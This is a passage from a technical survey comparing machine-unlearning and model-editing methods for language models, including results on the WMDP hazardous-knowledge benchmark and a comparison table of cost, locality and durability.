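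A model can also pass an unlearning test with its hazardous knowledge intact. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered another model's cybersecurity accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5% by redirecting activations while the model ran. Its MMLU score fell by less than a point, and its weights did not change.

GROM is the only direct editor in these comparisons with a WMDP result. ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and ZeroUnlearn require facts in the form of a subject, a relation and an object, and WMDP's papers aren't in that form. For its WMDP test, GROM uses RMU's idea of shifting every forget-set input in one random direction.

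*Recover-to-Forget* appears to be the only learned editor with results labelled WMDP. Liu and colleagues report that its trained network prevented the target answer in 86.5% of cases and kept 95.0% of general performance, compared with 82.3% and 90.4% for an update with the full gradient. This result is odd because the network was trained to approximate full gradients. One likely reason is that it averages over five wordings of each request, while the full-gradient baseline uses one.

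These figures are weak evidence about hazardous capabilities. The paper describes WMDP as a collection of heavily memorised sentences, and its success rate measures how often answers no longer appear, not accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The comparison also leaves out NPO, RMU and the direct editors. Liu and colleagues train the network on a smaller model and apply it to a larger one. Their error bound for this transfer subtracts one model's full gradient from the other's, which is possible only if both models have the same number of weights.

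### Why a capability is not one edit request

The request to remove Ms Reyes's address differs from a request to remove skill in cyberattacks in three ways: it fits in a sentence, its gradient is a sum of a few outer products, and a test question can check the result.

A forget set for such a skill is a whole corpus. *Beyond Forgetting* trains for 500 steps on four texts per step, with up to 500 tokens per text, for a total of up to a million tokens. In a layer of width 4,096, the sum of a million outer products can have full rank, so the compact form that makes MEND possible gives no saving. MEND could still process the tokens one at a time and add up the results, but what the tokens have in common would dominate the sum. In biology papers, that includes scientific English and ordinary biology.

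The initial gradient also describes only the first step. Gradient-based unlearning recomputes the gradient after every update, and by step 500 the model may be producing the same answers in a different way. An editor that sees only the initial gradient would have to predict these changes in one pass.

An editor that removes a model's knowledge of a subject would need thousands of training examples. These could come from harmless subjects, such as medieval heraldry or the rules of cricket, each with a small corpus and automatically written exam questions. Training could reward a low score on one subject and unchanged scores on related subjects. The editor might then work on a hazardous subject it had never seen, though PropMEND's weak results on new entities and relations are a reason to doubt this.

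### The three families side by side

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. Most entries for learned editors concern replacement. "Untested" means no published test seems to exist.

| | Learned editors | Gradient-based unlearning | Direct editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Many sample requests for training, then one request | Forget set, usually with a sample of retained data | Facts with a named subject, plus general text; GROM takes plain text |
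| Cost before the first request | From minutes to a day of training | None | One pass over general text |
| Cost per request | 0.01 seconds with MEND, 2.9 with Recover-to-Forget | 1 to 7 minutes for most TOFU runs, 20 to 24 for WMDP | 3 to 4 seconds per fact with MEMIT or ROME; 12 seconds for WMDP with GROM |
| Scope tested | Facts (mostly replaced), stereotypes, unsafe answers, image concepts; WMDP exam accuracy untested | Facts, stereotypes, image concepts, hazardous knowledge | Facts and image concepts; hazardous knowledge only with GROM |
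| Locality | Poor on neighbouring facts unless training includes them | From total collapse with gradient ascent to moderate losses with NPO | From almost no damage to an unusable model, depending on settings |
| Paraphrase generalization | Good for replaced facts; little evidence for removed ones | Weak when the question format changes | Fairly good with AlphaEdit and GROM; other question formats largely untested |
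| Durability under ordinary fine-tuning | Replaced facts fade; removed facts untested | Harmless retraining often restores knowledge | Replaced facts fade; removed facts untested |
| Durability under relearning | Tested only with data that contains the removed fact | Usually poor | Untested; GROM withstands 4-bit rounding |
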